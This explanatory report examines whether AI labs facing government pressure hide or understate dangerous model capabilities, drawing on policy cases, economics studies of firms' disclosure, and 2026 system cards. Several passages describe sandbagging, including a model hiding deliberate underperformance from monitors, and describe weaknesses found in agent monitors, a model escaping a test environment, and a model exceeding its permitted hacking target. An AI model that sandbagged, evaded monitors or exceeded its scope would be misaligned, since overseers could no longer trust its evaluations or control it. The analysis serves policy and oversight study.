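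Canadian law allowed OpenAI to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter but didn't require it, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. Ministers summoned the company to Ottawa. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said afterwards that the government would make changes itself if OpenAI didn't do so "very quickly", The Logic reported.

Two days after the meeting, OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to the AI minister, Evan Solomon. She said OpenAI had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible several months earlier and would report Van Rootselaar's first account if it discovered the account today. A user no longer has to reveal a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will consider a referral. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, which ministers had asked for, and better detection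 of banned users who return. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

Solomon says Sam Altman agreed on 4 March to apply the new criteria to old cases as well (Tumbler Ridge Lines, *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*). OpenAI did not specifically confirm this when BetaKit asked (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

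Looser criteria for reporting users will catch more dangerous people but also flag more harmless ones. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning violence. If a filter catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest, it produces about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is dangerous. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but only by reading private conversations.

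OpenAI contacted the police after the shootings and gave them the second account. But British Columbia's attorney general said in September that the company had refused to share the chat history with the province, which was suing it (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

In June the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate social media and chatbots. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a new commission would have to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the national police about a risk of death or serious injury. Chatbot operators would have to tell the commission how many such reports they make and what criteria, if any, they use. If a user expressed an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to human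 help.

Bill C-34 states that operators don't have to search proactively for harmful content. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group that opposes the bill, thinks they would have to monitor everything anyway. In The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, he argues that vague duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would lead companies to keep more conversations and send more of them to the police. He is probably right about the incentive to over-report, but a model can recognise a threat and interrupt the conversation without anyone storing or reading it. The bill's rule on interrupting conversations therefore wouldn't by itself require a permanent record.

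In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist favored greater openness about how companies handle such cases over more reports to police. The Safe Social Media Act includes measures of both kinds. The bill was still in committee in early December, and *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) predicted changes.

OpenAI got into trouble because it had found the account and decided not to report it. A company that never looked would have had no internal debate for a newspaper to uncover, so punishing only failures to report could discourage monitoring. OpenAI responded by promising to detect more, but it was under heavy public pressure. A smaller lab without that pressure might prefer not to look.

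### What could a lab copy, and what would it lose?

A lab that quietly complies with surveillance demands can keep all its safety monitoring, but the logs it keeps for safety then also serve government surveillance. Users who distrust the government may notice, and some would move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The people with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to switch.

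Going to court also does not stop the monitoring. Yahoo's case delayed its compliance by about six months, but few start-ups could risk a fine that doubles every week. A lab that loses in secret may make it easier for officials to persuade its competitors to comply, as Yahoo's loss did.

Apple's approach of making compliance impossible is harder for an AI lab to copy. Apple can store a backup that it can't read, but a question has to be decrypted before a model can answer it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 for its own AI features, comes close to a solution. The user's device checks that a server is running software that Apple has published for inspection, then sends it an encrypted request. The server decrypts the request, runs the model and deletes the data after replying, so Apple keeps nothing that it could give to the police.

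A lab that did this with a frontier model could still run automatic filters on the server, but its staff couldn't investigate afterwards. OpenAI's staff, for example, couldn't have reviewed Van Rootselaar's account. If an attacker split a hacking job into 20 innocent-looking requests, each with a 2% chance of triggering a filter, the attack would have about a two-thirds chance of triggering nothing. A lab with logs can examine the 20 requests together, which is why Anthropic keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days. A lab without logs would also struggle to link several accounts to one attacker, or to notice a competitor copying its model through thousands of accounts.

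Deleting logs after a few weeks limits how far back a warrant can reach and still lets the lab investigate recent attacks. But officials can ask a lab to preserve an account's data while they seek a warrant. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright lawsuit went further and ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. The order lasted several months.

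A lab can also avoid learning about its model by testing it too little. That mainly protects the lab, whereas customers benefit when Apple doesn't know what is in their backups.

Only a very small firm, or one facing a foreign government, can realistically withdraw. Levison could close Lavabit because he owned it, but a lab with billions from investors can't do that. It could leave a smaller market, as the messaging service Signal may leave Canada over another bill, C-22, which Geist has covered on his podcast. But a lab that left Canada to avoid reporting its users could no longer monitor them. Canadians could still run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company would see a threat of violence.

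## What do studies find about firms that fear the state will take from them?

Economists have tested whether companies make themselves look poorer or smaller when a government might take something from them. Their samples include tens of thousands of companies, so one unusual firm like Lavabit or Apple can't determine the result. But nearly all the data concern profits, cash and staff numbers, not dangerous technology.

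### Reporting smaller profits

Large, profitable companies attract taxes, regulation and hostility from politicians, and accounting researchers call the resulting losses political costs. Watts and Zimmerman (1978), in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, predicted that large companies would support new accounting rules that lowered their reported profits. They tested this on companies' letters to the FASB, which sets American accounting standards, about a proposal to adjust accounts for inflation. The letters fitted the prediction, but they show only what companies lobbied for.

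Later researchers looked at the accounts themselves. A company's profit differs from the cash it takes in by amounts called accruals, such as depreciation and allowances for customers who may not pay. Managers have to estimate some of these, so they can lower the profit without hiding any cash. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, used each company's equipment and change in sales to predict its normal accruals, and treated the rest, called discretionary accruals, as the managers' choice. If normal accruals would lower a company's profit by $20 million and its actual accruals lower it by $35 million, the extra $15 million is discretionary.

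Jones studied 23 American companies in industries that had asked for protection from imports. Poor results would help their case, because the US International Trade Commission had to decide whether imports had injured them. The companies' discretionary accruals lowered profits more than usual in the year the commission finished its investigation. But the sample is small, and companies that really are losing to imports may have honest reasons for unusual accruals, such as writing off idle factories. These companies also wanted help from the state, which is different from fearing it.

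*The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* found that companies had lower discretionary accruals in the years they were under antitrust investigation. A matched group of companies not under investigation showed no such change, which makes the result more convincing.

The study closest to a lab's situation is about oil companies. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, petrol prices jumped and American oil companies expected large profits and public anger. Han and Wang (1998), in *Political costs and earnings management of oil companies*, found that the companies that expected to gain used accruals to reduce their reported quarterly profits. Companies usually announce good results early, but these companies stopped doing so during the crisis.

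The finding that oil companies understated their profits is less secure than the finding that they delayed announcing good news. *The Effects of Firm Growth and Model Specification Choices* (Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh, 2017) showed that the usual models misjudge quarterly accruals when a company is growing quickly. Oil companies' sales were rising fast in late 1990, so part of the apparent understatement could be an error in the estimate. Also, during the oil price rises of the Arab Spring, mostly smaller producers lowered their reported profits, although politicians pay them less attention. The finding about delayed good news doesn't depend on these models.

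A lab has similar room for judgement when it tests a model. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 20% of attempts. If the lab allows one attempt, the success rate is 20%. If it allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the rate is about 89%. Both figures are accurate, and a lab nervous about officials could publish the lower one.

Investors limit this kind of understatement. *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*, from the Smith School of Business, describes research on later import cases and explains that listed companies want a high share price as well as protection from imports. Private companies, which don't have analysts following them, understated their profits more. Frontier labs constantly need to impress investors and customers, so they resemble listed companies more than private ones, even when their shares aren't listed.

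### Where officials can take what they see

The American companies above risked a fine or a new tax, but in some countries the government may take a company's profits. In *Property Rights Protection, Corporate Transparency, and Growth*, Durnev, Errunza and Molchanov (2009) examined 42,438 companies in 69 countries. They treated each industry's transparency score in the United States as the level that industry needs, then subtracted the industry's score in each other country. Russian petroleum companies scored 0.08 and American ones 1.57, a gap of 1.49. Indian electronics companies were slightly more transparent than American ones.

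Industries with large gaps later invested less efficiently and grew more slowly, especially in countries where the risk of expropriation was high. Durnev and colleagues compared industries within each country, so a generally weak economy can't explain the pattern. The pattern also held when they allowed for companies hiding profits from tax authorities, or for weak legal protection of investors.

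The study measures transparency indirectly, using four parts. The two with the most weight come from share prices, for example how well today's price predicts later profits. Only one part counts what companies publish, from a list of 91 possible items, and it covers just 1,494 companies. A share price can also be uninformative because few people trade the share. So the study shows that opaque industries do worse where governments are predatory, but it is weaker evidence that managers chose to be opaque out of fear.

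Oil prices allow a better test of the motive. Seizing an oil company is worth more when oil is expensive, and a single company has little effect on the world price. Durnev and Guriev (2008), in *The Resource Curse*, used this variation across 72 industries and 51 countries over 16 years. A later version, *Resource Curse*, covers more than 16,000 companies in 84 countries and finds that companies prone to expropriation are less transparent where property rights are weak. According to Durnev and colleagues, when oil prices are high, oil companies lower their reported income by writing off assets and using accruals.

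These studies assume that officials can't see a company's true profits. Durnev and colleagues accept that companies would report truthfully if the state could always find out who was hiding something. American officials fall between these two cases, since they can test any model a lab gives them but can't easily discover one it keeps to itself. American labs can also sue, as Anthropic did with partial success. The studies therefore predict less concealment from a lab in California than from one in a country whose courts won't rule against the government.

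Openness may attract officials who want money. *The Dark Side of Corporate Transparency in Developing Countries* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2017) finds that companies in developing countries that have their accounts audited report more trouble with corruption, and that the link is stronger where institutions are weak. It concludes that reliable accounts expose a company to expropriation. But successful companies are more likely both to hire auditors and to attract requests for bribes, so the accounts may not be the cause.

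Companies can also change what they own. Caprio, Faccio and McConnell (2013), in *Sheltering Corporate Assets from Political Extraction*, found that companies in 109 countries held less cash and other liquid assets where corruption was worse. They put more into factories, equipment and inventory, which are harder to take, and paid out more in dividends. This is a correlation between countries, which differ in many other ways, such as how easily companies can borrow.

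Evidence from within single countries is divided. *Corruption and Corporate Financial Policy* (Ren and Zhao, 2016) reports that when corrupt officials fell from power in Chinese provinces, companies there increased their cash compared with companies elsewhere. This supports Caprio and colleagues, since the companies held more cash once there was less risk of losing it. The increase was concentrated in private companies and in companies with political ties.

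In the United States, the opposite happened after the Supreme Court narrowed bribery law in 2016 by overturning the conviction of Bob McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia. The companies most exposed to bribery then held more cash, presumably to pay for political protection, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How a Supreme Court Anti-Bribery Decision Helped Create a Corporate Protection Racket* (2023). They gained from weaker enforcement but lost value overall.

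Both reactions are possible for a lab. Model weights resemble cash in that anyone who takes a copy can use it at once. But a lab can't convert a finished model into something harder to seize, so its nearest equivalent to holding less cash is to avoid training the model at all. A strong model also gives the lab something to bargain with, however. Anthropic promised early access to future models as part of the settlement that brought Fable 5 back, and that promise would have been worth little to officials if they had expected those models to be mediocre.

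### Stopping at 49 employees

French companies with at least 50 employees must set up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties, and far more companies report 49 employees than 50. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on French companies from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of these duties from how many companies stopped growing just below 50 employees. They put the cost to a company as equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and, in their main scenario, the total loss to the French economy at about 3.4% of GDP.

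That calculation assumes that companies report their number of employees accurately. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu checked this in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022) and found that many of these companies had more employees than they declared. In a summary for the French research institute IPP, *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, they say that the peak at 49 appears in companies' tax returns, and that the duties companies meet depend on the number of employees they declare, not the number they actually have. Weak inspection allows this under-reporting. They therefore urge caution about cost estimates that assume full compliance, such as Garicano and colleagues'.

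Some of the companies that seemed to stay small were concealing their size. Outsiders could easily misread AI labs in the same way. If labs' published hacking scores bunched just under a government threshold, outsiders couldn't tell whether the labs had built weaker models or underreported the scores of strong ones. The leading labs did not stay below the training-compute thresholds, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

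A government can check a handful of AI labs more easily than French inspectors can visit thousands of small companies. But an inspector can count a company's staff in an afternoon, while testing a model takes specialists, computing power and the lab's cooperation, and the result is still uncertain.

### Soviet targets

Soviet managers earned bonuses worth 40 to 60% of their monthly salary for meeting output targets, and more for exceeding them, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*. Under the theory of the ratchet effect, they would still hold back output to keep later targets low.

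Economists have disagreed about whether Soviet-type economies really had a ratchet, in which planners raise a firm's targets after it performs well. In 1980 David Granick used statistics to argue that Soviet planners did not do this. Michael Keren replied in *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* with data showing that East German planners did adjust targets partly in response to performance, and he argued that Granick's own Soviet sources suggested the same. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues questioned whether a manager who expects the ratchet will necessarily hold back.

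However, the Soviet archives also record many managers who exaggerated their output. Harrison (2011), in *Forging Success*, examined cases from 1943 to 1962 in which managers padded their figures to meet the plan. Courts rarely punished them. The fraud commonly involved a conspiracy, because a manager could seldom falsify the accounts alone. The archives hold detected cases, so they are a poor guide to how common the practice was. They are also likely to miss managers who quietly produced too little, because meeting an easy target broke no law.

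Padding output and hiding capacity are both ways to make the target easy to meet. Similarly, if officials restrict models that are good at hacking and have weak safeguards, a lab has a reason to understate the hacking ability and exaggerate the safeguards. An outside tester who checked only for hidden capabilities would miss the exaggerated safeguards.

### When scrutiny makes companies more open

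Some companies under threat have disclosed more. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, other oil companies expected new rules. Patten (1992), in *Intra-industry Environmental Disclosures in Response to the Alaskan Oil Spill*, found that these companies wrote more about the environment in their next annual reports. But companies choose what to put in such passages and may use them mainly to reassure people.

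Openness can also benefit a firm. In December 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and investors expected stricter regulation of the whole chemical industry. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) examined 47 other chemical companies. Those that had already disclosed more about their environmental record lost less of their market value. Investors may have thought these companies had less to fear from regulators, or the companies may have been cleaner.

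Oil companies hid their profits in 1990 but said more about pollution after 1989, perhaps because officials wanted different things from them. High profits give officials a reason to take a share, and the companies could say little to change that. With pollution, a company could hope to persuade officials that it already had the problem under control. By this reasoning, a lab has a reason to describe its safeguards at length if it expects officials to regulate them, and to keep quiet about how capable its model is if it expects officials to commandeer the model.

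These findings don't predict what any particular lab will do. Even Jones had 23 companies, and there are perhaps five American labs at the frontier. Suppose each lab was equally likely to lengthen or shorten its safety reports for reasons unrelated to the government. All five would shorten them by chance one time in 32, but at least four would shorten them about one time in five. Labs also copy each other, so they aren't five independent cases.

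### China's 48-hour rule

China is closer to the AI case because its government has claimed a right to know about dangerous technical discoveries. In July 2021, three Chinese agencies published rules on software vulnerabilities that took effect that September. A company must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, and it may not tell any foreigner about an unpublished flaw except the maker of the affected product.

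The rule was only months old when the ministry enforced it against Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, told the Apache Software Foundation in the United States about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that a great many programs use to keep records. The ministry learned of the flaw from someone else on 9 December, 15 days later, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. It suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats.

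Alibaba Cloud said that it had not realised how serious the flaw was and had failed to share the information in time. According to the South China Morning Post, the new regulation requires companies to report flaws in their own software, but Log4j belonged to Apache. If so, the ministry punished Alibaba for something the rule barely covered, if at all. The suspension was a mild penalty, but *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called it a warning to other technology companies. A cautious company would conclude that it should report every flaw it finds, even when the rule doesn't require it.

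A US congressional commission found in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, exploits flaws that companies report under the rule. Cary and Del Rosso's *Sleight of hand* (2023), from the American think tank the Atlantic Council, describes how this works. Temple-Raston (2024) sums up the finding as the government passing the flaws on to state-sponsored hackers. A company that obeys the rule may therefore be helping its own government hack its customers abroad.

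The Atlantic Council's report *Dragon Tails* (2022) also examined how much Chinese researchers contribute to finding flaws in foreign products. It describes Chinese teams dominating the leading international hacking contests until 2018, when the government stopped them from taking part abroad. The effect of the 2021 reporting rule is harder to isolate than the effect of that ban, because a few gifted people find a large share of the flaws. Lawfare gives the example of Yuki Chen, who moved from the team 360 Vulcan to Cyber Kunlun in 2020. 360 Vulcan's reports to Microsoft fell sharply and Cyber Kunlun's surged, with Chen responsible for 62% of them. A drop in the national total after a new law might only mean that someone like Chen has changed jobs or retired.

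Counts of reports to Microsoft also can't show whether Chinese companies now look less hard for flaws in their own products, where the rule gives them the most reason to under-test. But the rule clearly made companies tell the state sooner and restricted what they could tell anyone else.

### Chinese labs in 2026

The Chinese government has since applied similar pressure to AI labs and the people who work for them. By May 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose whom to restrict by their importance to the country as well as their seniority. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that two founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had bought, had already learned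 at a meeting in Beijing in March that they couldn't leave the country.

New rules in September let officials impose exit bans on people they consider a danger to China's industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express). Officials should normally give the person written reasons, but DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* notes an exception for national security. Later that month Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, according to a Ukrainian summary by InternetUA.

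These restrictions give individual engineers a reason to seem unimportant. They could also push ambitious people to leave China early in their careers, before officials notice them. Either response would deprive Chinese labs of talent, even if no lab decided to build less.

In July, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Concern about Anthropic's Mythos had made the officials keener to protect Chinese technology. In October, the Commerce Ministry published a draft export control list. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the list would restrict exports of core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2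 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Foreign customers could still use these models over the internet, and open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

A limit based on rank is odd because a lab can cross it without changing anything if a competitor withdraws a model. It also gives a lab near tenth place a reason to avoid published rankings. Since safety is one of the measures, a lab could become subject to export controls by making its model safer.

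Exporters had to register from 16 October, and by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received approval to deploy their models overseas, according to state media cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas* (2026). The immediate effect, at least for these two labs, was that they disclosed more to the state.

The strongest evidence that labs weaken their models under state pressure comes from the following month. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot made similar cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The draft ban would cover exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks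 or military targets, so a model with less offensive ability should be easier to export. A model that customers can use only through Alibaba's servers would escape most of the restrictions.

The timing and the incentive are both consistent with this explanation, but the labs had other reasons. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models would soon be able to do real harm. In October the security company CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had broken out of a UK AISI test environment. American labs were restricting their best hacking models too. A month is also too short to plan and train a large model. But the labs could have retrained a nearly finished one in that time, and they had known since July what officials were considering.

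Tencent and Moonshot don't appear to have concealed anything, since the reductions are public knowledge, but it is less clear what they kept. One analyst told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these hacking abilities as strategic assets, which is a reason for the government to want a full-strength version at home. Xiaojian Li, who runs the safety company Fangcun AI, recommends leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data, which would leave a lab with no stronger version to give the state.

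Alibaba's next models could soon provide a clearer test. In September, before the draft appeared, the company announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, well above the proposed limit of 2 trillion. If it now stops at 1.9 trillion while its competitors abroad keep building larger models, the export rule will be a likely cause.

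## Can a lab hide a dangerous capability, and have labs disclosed less since June 2026?

Tencent and Moonshot cut their models' hacking functions openly, so outsiders knew about the change. A lab that concealed a capability would leave outsiders far less evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions on how governments might respond to advanced AI, including which dangerous capabilities a government will want to control alone and how much of private AI development it should be able to see. A lab's willingness to show officials its work probably depends on which capabilities it expects the government to reserve for itself.

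In 2026 code-breaking was the clearest candidate for a dangerous capability that a lab could hide. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and told the US government before they told the public. The government then asked them to pause the research.

### Ways to conceal a capability

The least conspicuous way to hide a dangerous capability is to test too little. If a model fails all 20 attempts to break into a test network, the lab can truthfully report no successes. But a model that succeeds 14% of the time would also fail all 20 attempts about 5% of the time, and an attacker who tried ten times with that model would have a 78% chance of getting in. To rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence, the lab would need about 300 failures in a row. Large tests are expensive, so a small number of attempts isn't proof of bad faith.

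A lab could also test properly and leave out some of the results. If the lab normally publishes the same tests for every model, readers can notice a missing score, but they can't notice that a test they never knew about was left out.

Outside testers have to trust that the lab has given them its strongest version of a model, with the tools and computing time its own staff would use. A model might also underperform without the lab's knowledge. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from monitoring systems when tests prompted it to evade them, according to Finance.ua's Ukrainian report *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI found no sign that the model concealed information in its ordinary reasoning.

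The most thorough way to hide a capability is to keep the model in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* focuses on models that labs use for their own research, training and testing. Such a model can repay its cost without any customer seeing it. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average.

The paper also considers why labs might say little about these models. Details about computing power could alert competitors to a new model long before its release, and a lab that admits its models work with little human oversight could attract regulators. It proposes that labs give the public summaries and share the details privately with auditors or regulators. This would protect trade secrets, but it wouldn't help a lab that is mainly worried about regulators.

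The paper argues that although regulators may dislike what they find, a developer gains from identifying a bad practice before it causes a serious incident. This is a good reason to report a safety fault, which the lab can fix, but a much weaker reason to report a capability that the state might want for itself.

### What makes a secret hard to keep

Outside testers can expose a weak test by running a better one. David Rein of METR, an AI testing organization, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But testers need the lab's permission to access its systems, and government testers can't publish their findings unless their superiors approve.

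In June 2026, officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI was among the companies that talked to the administration about preserving the centre's power. The NSA's part in testing meanwhile grew. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. The NSA's involvement may make it harder for a lab to deceive the government, but not the public.

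Rivals make it harder for a lab to hide a discovery because labs tend to make similar discoveries at about the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic found their cryptographic weaknesses separately. If each of two competitors has a 10% chance every month of making and reporting the same discovery that a lab is hiding, the chance that neither has done so after six months is 28%. A competitor's report wouldn't prove that the first lab had the capability, but officials would know to ask the first lab about it. Business partners can also report a lab, as Amazon did in June.

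People who know about a lab's unpublished work can also leak it. In late November, Anthropic was preparing to publish theoretical papers on cryptography and had shown drafts to outside specialists. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a scrambled version of one paper's title on 29 November. Someone had worked out the title by 7:10 the next morning, according to the timeline in Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Anthropic published the papers that evening.

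The more important secret, about advances in code-breaking, lasted much longer. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs and the administration had been discussing these advances since the summer, and that nothing came out for months. Many people must have known, including staff at several companies and agencies. Evidently, a group that size can keep a secret for a few months when its members think that talking would help attackers. They might be less willing to stay quiet if they thought a company was hiding a danger from everyone, including the government.

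Investors also put some pressure on labs to disclose dangerous capabilities. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that Anthropic recently sold shares to the public. American law forbids listed companies to mislead investors about facts that matter to the share price, so an executive who knowingly called a dangerous model harmless would take a personal legal risk. But the law doesn't require companies to disclose everything they know, so a lab could often comply by saying nothing. Employees and partners who know a secret about encryption may also be tempted to trade on it. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply after the government's warnings in December.

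The commercial reward for announcing a strong model is probably the biggest obstacle to hiding one. But a lab would gain little commercially from announcing that its model can break codes, because code-breaking has few lawful customers outside intelligence agencies.

### System cards before and after the June order

OpenAI's models allow the most direct comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol was too far along in June for the export controls on Anthropic to have shaped it, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, nearly three months after them. OpenAI published these results for both models:

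| Test, without the usual safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known software flaws into working attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym: a harder test of the same kind of skill | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Going beyond the permitted target during a hacking task | 48% of cases | Never |

Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, a model with this rating can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra carried out a complete browser attack, which Sol had not managed, by combining new flaws to run code outside a hardened browser's protective barrier. In other tests, it found and used two unknown flaws, which OpenAI said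 it was reporting to the software's maintainers.

OpenAI was the first lab to give one of its own models its highest danger rating. Publishing that rating is close to the opposite of sandbagging, and a lab that wanted to avoid the government's attention probably would not have done it. OpenAI also sold the model widely, with filters that block requests for working attacks, and offered security specialists fuller access through its Daybreak programme.

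The published documents show no obvious decline in disclosure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 70 pages before its chapter on dangerous capabilities, covering OpenAI's internal use of the model and tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also covers internal use, as well as the tests behind the "Critical" cybersecurity assessment.

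Once a model gets 100% on ExploitBench, the test can't show how much better its successor is, so a later card could report the same score for a far more dangerous model. OpenAI also tested Astra on a newer set of flaws that became public between June and August, which the model couldn't have memorised because its training data ended in April. Labs will need to keep replacing their tests so that published scores stay informative.

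Anthropic, which had published a long system card for Mythos Preview, also continued to disclose information after the June order. In November it released four papers on work by unreleased models. Google's decision to give Gemini 4 Argon only to security specialists was a public sign that the model was good at hacking.

On 1 December, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into its hardest simulated company network without help, and that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The finding still matters because a tester outside the company, employed by another government, had reached a similar view of the models' strength. It is weaker evidence about abilities that OpenAI hadn't already announced.

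Successful concealment leaves no public trace, so continued disclosure is evidence that labs aren't hiding capabilities, but not proof. A lab with one secret would still publish most of its results, since a sudden silence would raise suspicion. Suppose someone initially sees a 30% chance that a lab is hiding something. If an honest lab would certainly publish a card that looks complete, and one hiding something would do so 80% of the time, seeing such a card should lower that estimate only to about 26%.

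Outsiders may not be able to tell why a model is unreleased, either. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That reason is unrelated to government pressure, but VandeHei reports that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several unnamed models. In July, a White House official had denied that the government approves or rejects releases. If VandeHei is right, some models may be unreleased because of government decisions that neither the labs nor the government has disclosed.

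### The weaknesses in encryption

Disclosing hacking ability is a fairly easy test of a lab's candour. After Mythos Preview, officials expected every leading lab to build models that could break into computers, so OpenAI revealed little by confirming that its own could. Few people outside the labs knew that these models might also find mathematical flaws in encryption, so that ability would have been a good one to hide if labs had started hiding things after June.

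Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei, the labs hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The public learned about this in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who found out | What they learned |
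|---|---|---|
| From summer | The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre | The labs' models were making rapid progress on the mathematics behind encryption |
| 30 November | The public | Anthropic's models had produced theoretical results about newer kinds of encryption |
| 2 December | The public | AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use |
| 5 December | The public | OpenAI and Anthropic had each found weaknesses while testing unreleased models |

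The results that Anthropic published on 30 November concern lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, and are separate from the weaknesses that worried the government. One paper describes a quantum attack that is faster than earlier ones in theory, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At ordinary key sizes, it is far slower than existing methods. Three other papers increased Anthropic's confidence in a related family of lattice methods. More than 20 outside cryptographers agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking the current standards.

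Neither the government nor the labs have named the systems affected by the other discovery. In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies also said that the newer, quantum-resistant standards don't have these weaknesses and that the public faces no immediate threat.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the best guesses about the discovery. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, studied which methods the NSA told people to replace and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. Browsers and websites use these curves to agree on secret keys. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they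 would move away from P-256.

Cryptographers call a system "broken" if an attack beats the best previously known method, even if the attack is impractical to run. The best known method for breaking P-256 on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 11 trillion years. If someone found a method that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still take 40,000 years. The real improvement could be smaller or larger than in this example.

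That uncertainty helps explain two official statements from 2 December that seemed to conflict. The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", but it also said in a joint announcement with two other agencies that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, since spies can store encrypted messages now and read them years later when an attack becomes practical. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

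### Who benefited from the delay?

The labs had an ordinary reason to tell the government first, because publishing an attack before companies could replace the vulnerable software would have helped criminals. Researchers who find security flaws usually tell whoever can repair them and wait before publishing, so the months of public silence aren't evidence that the labs were afraid of the state.

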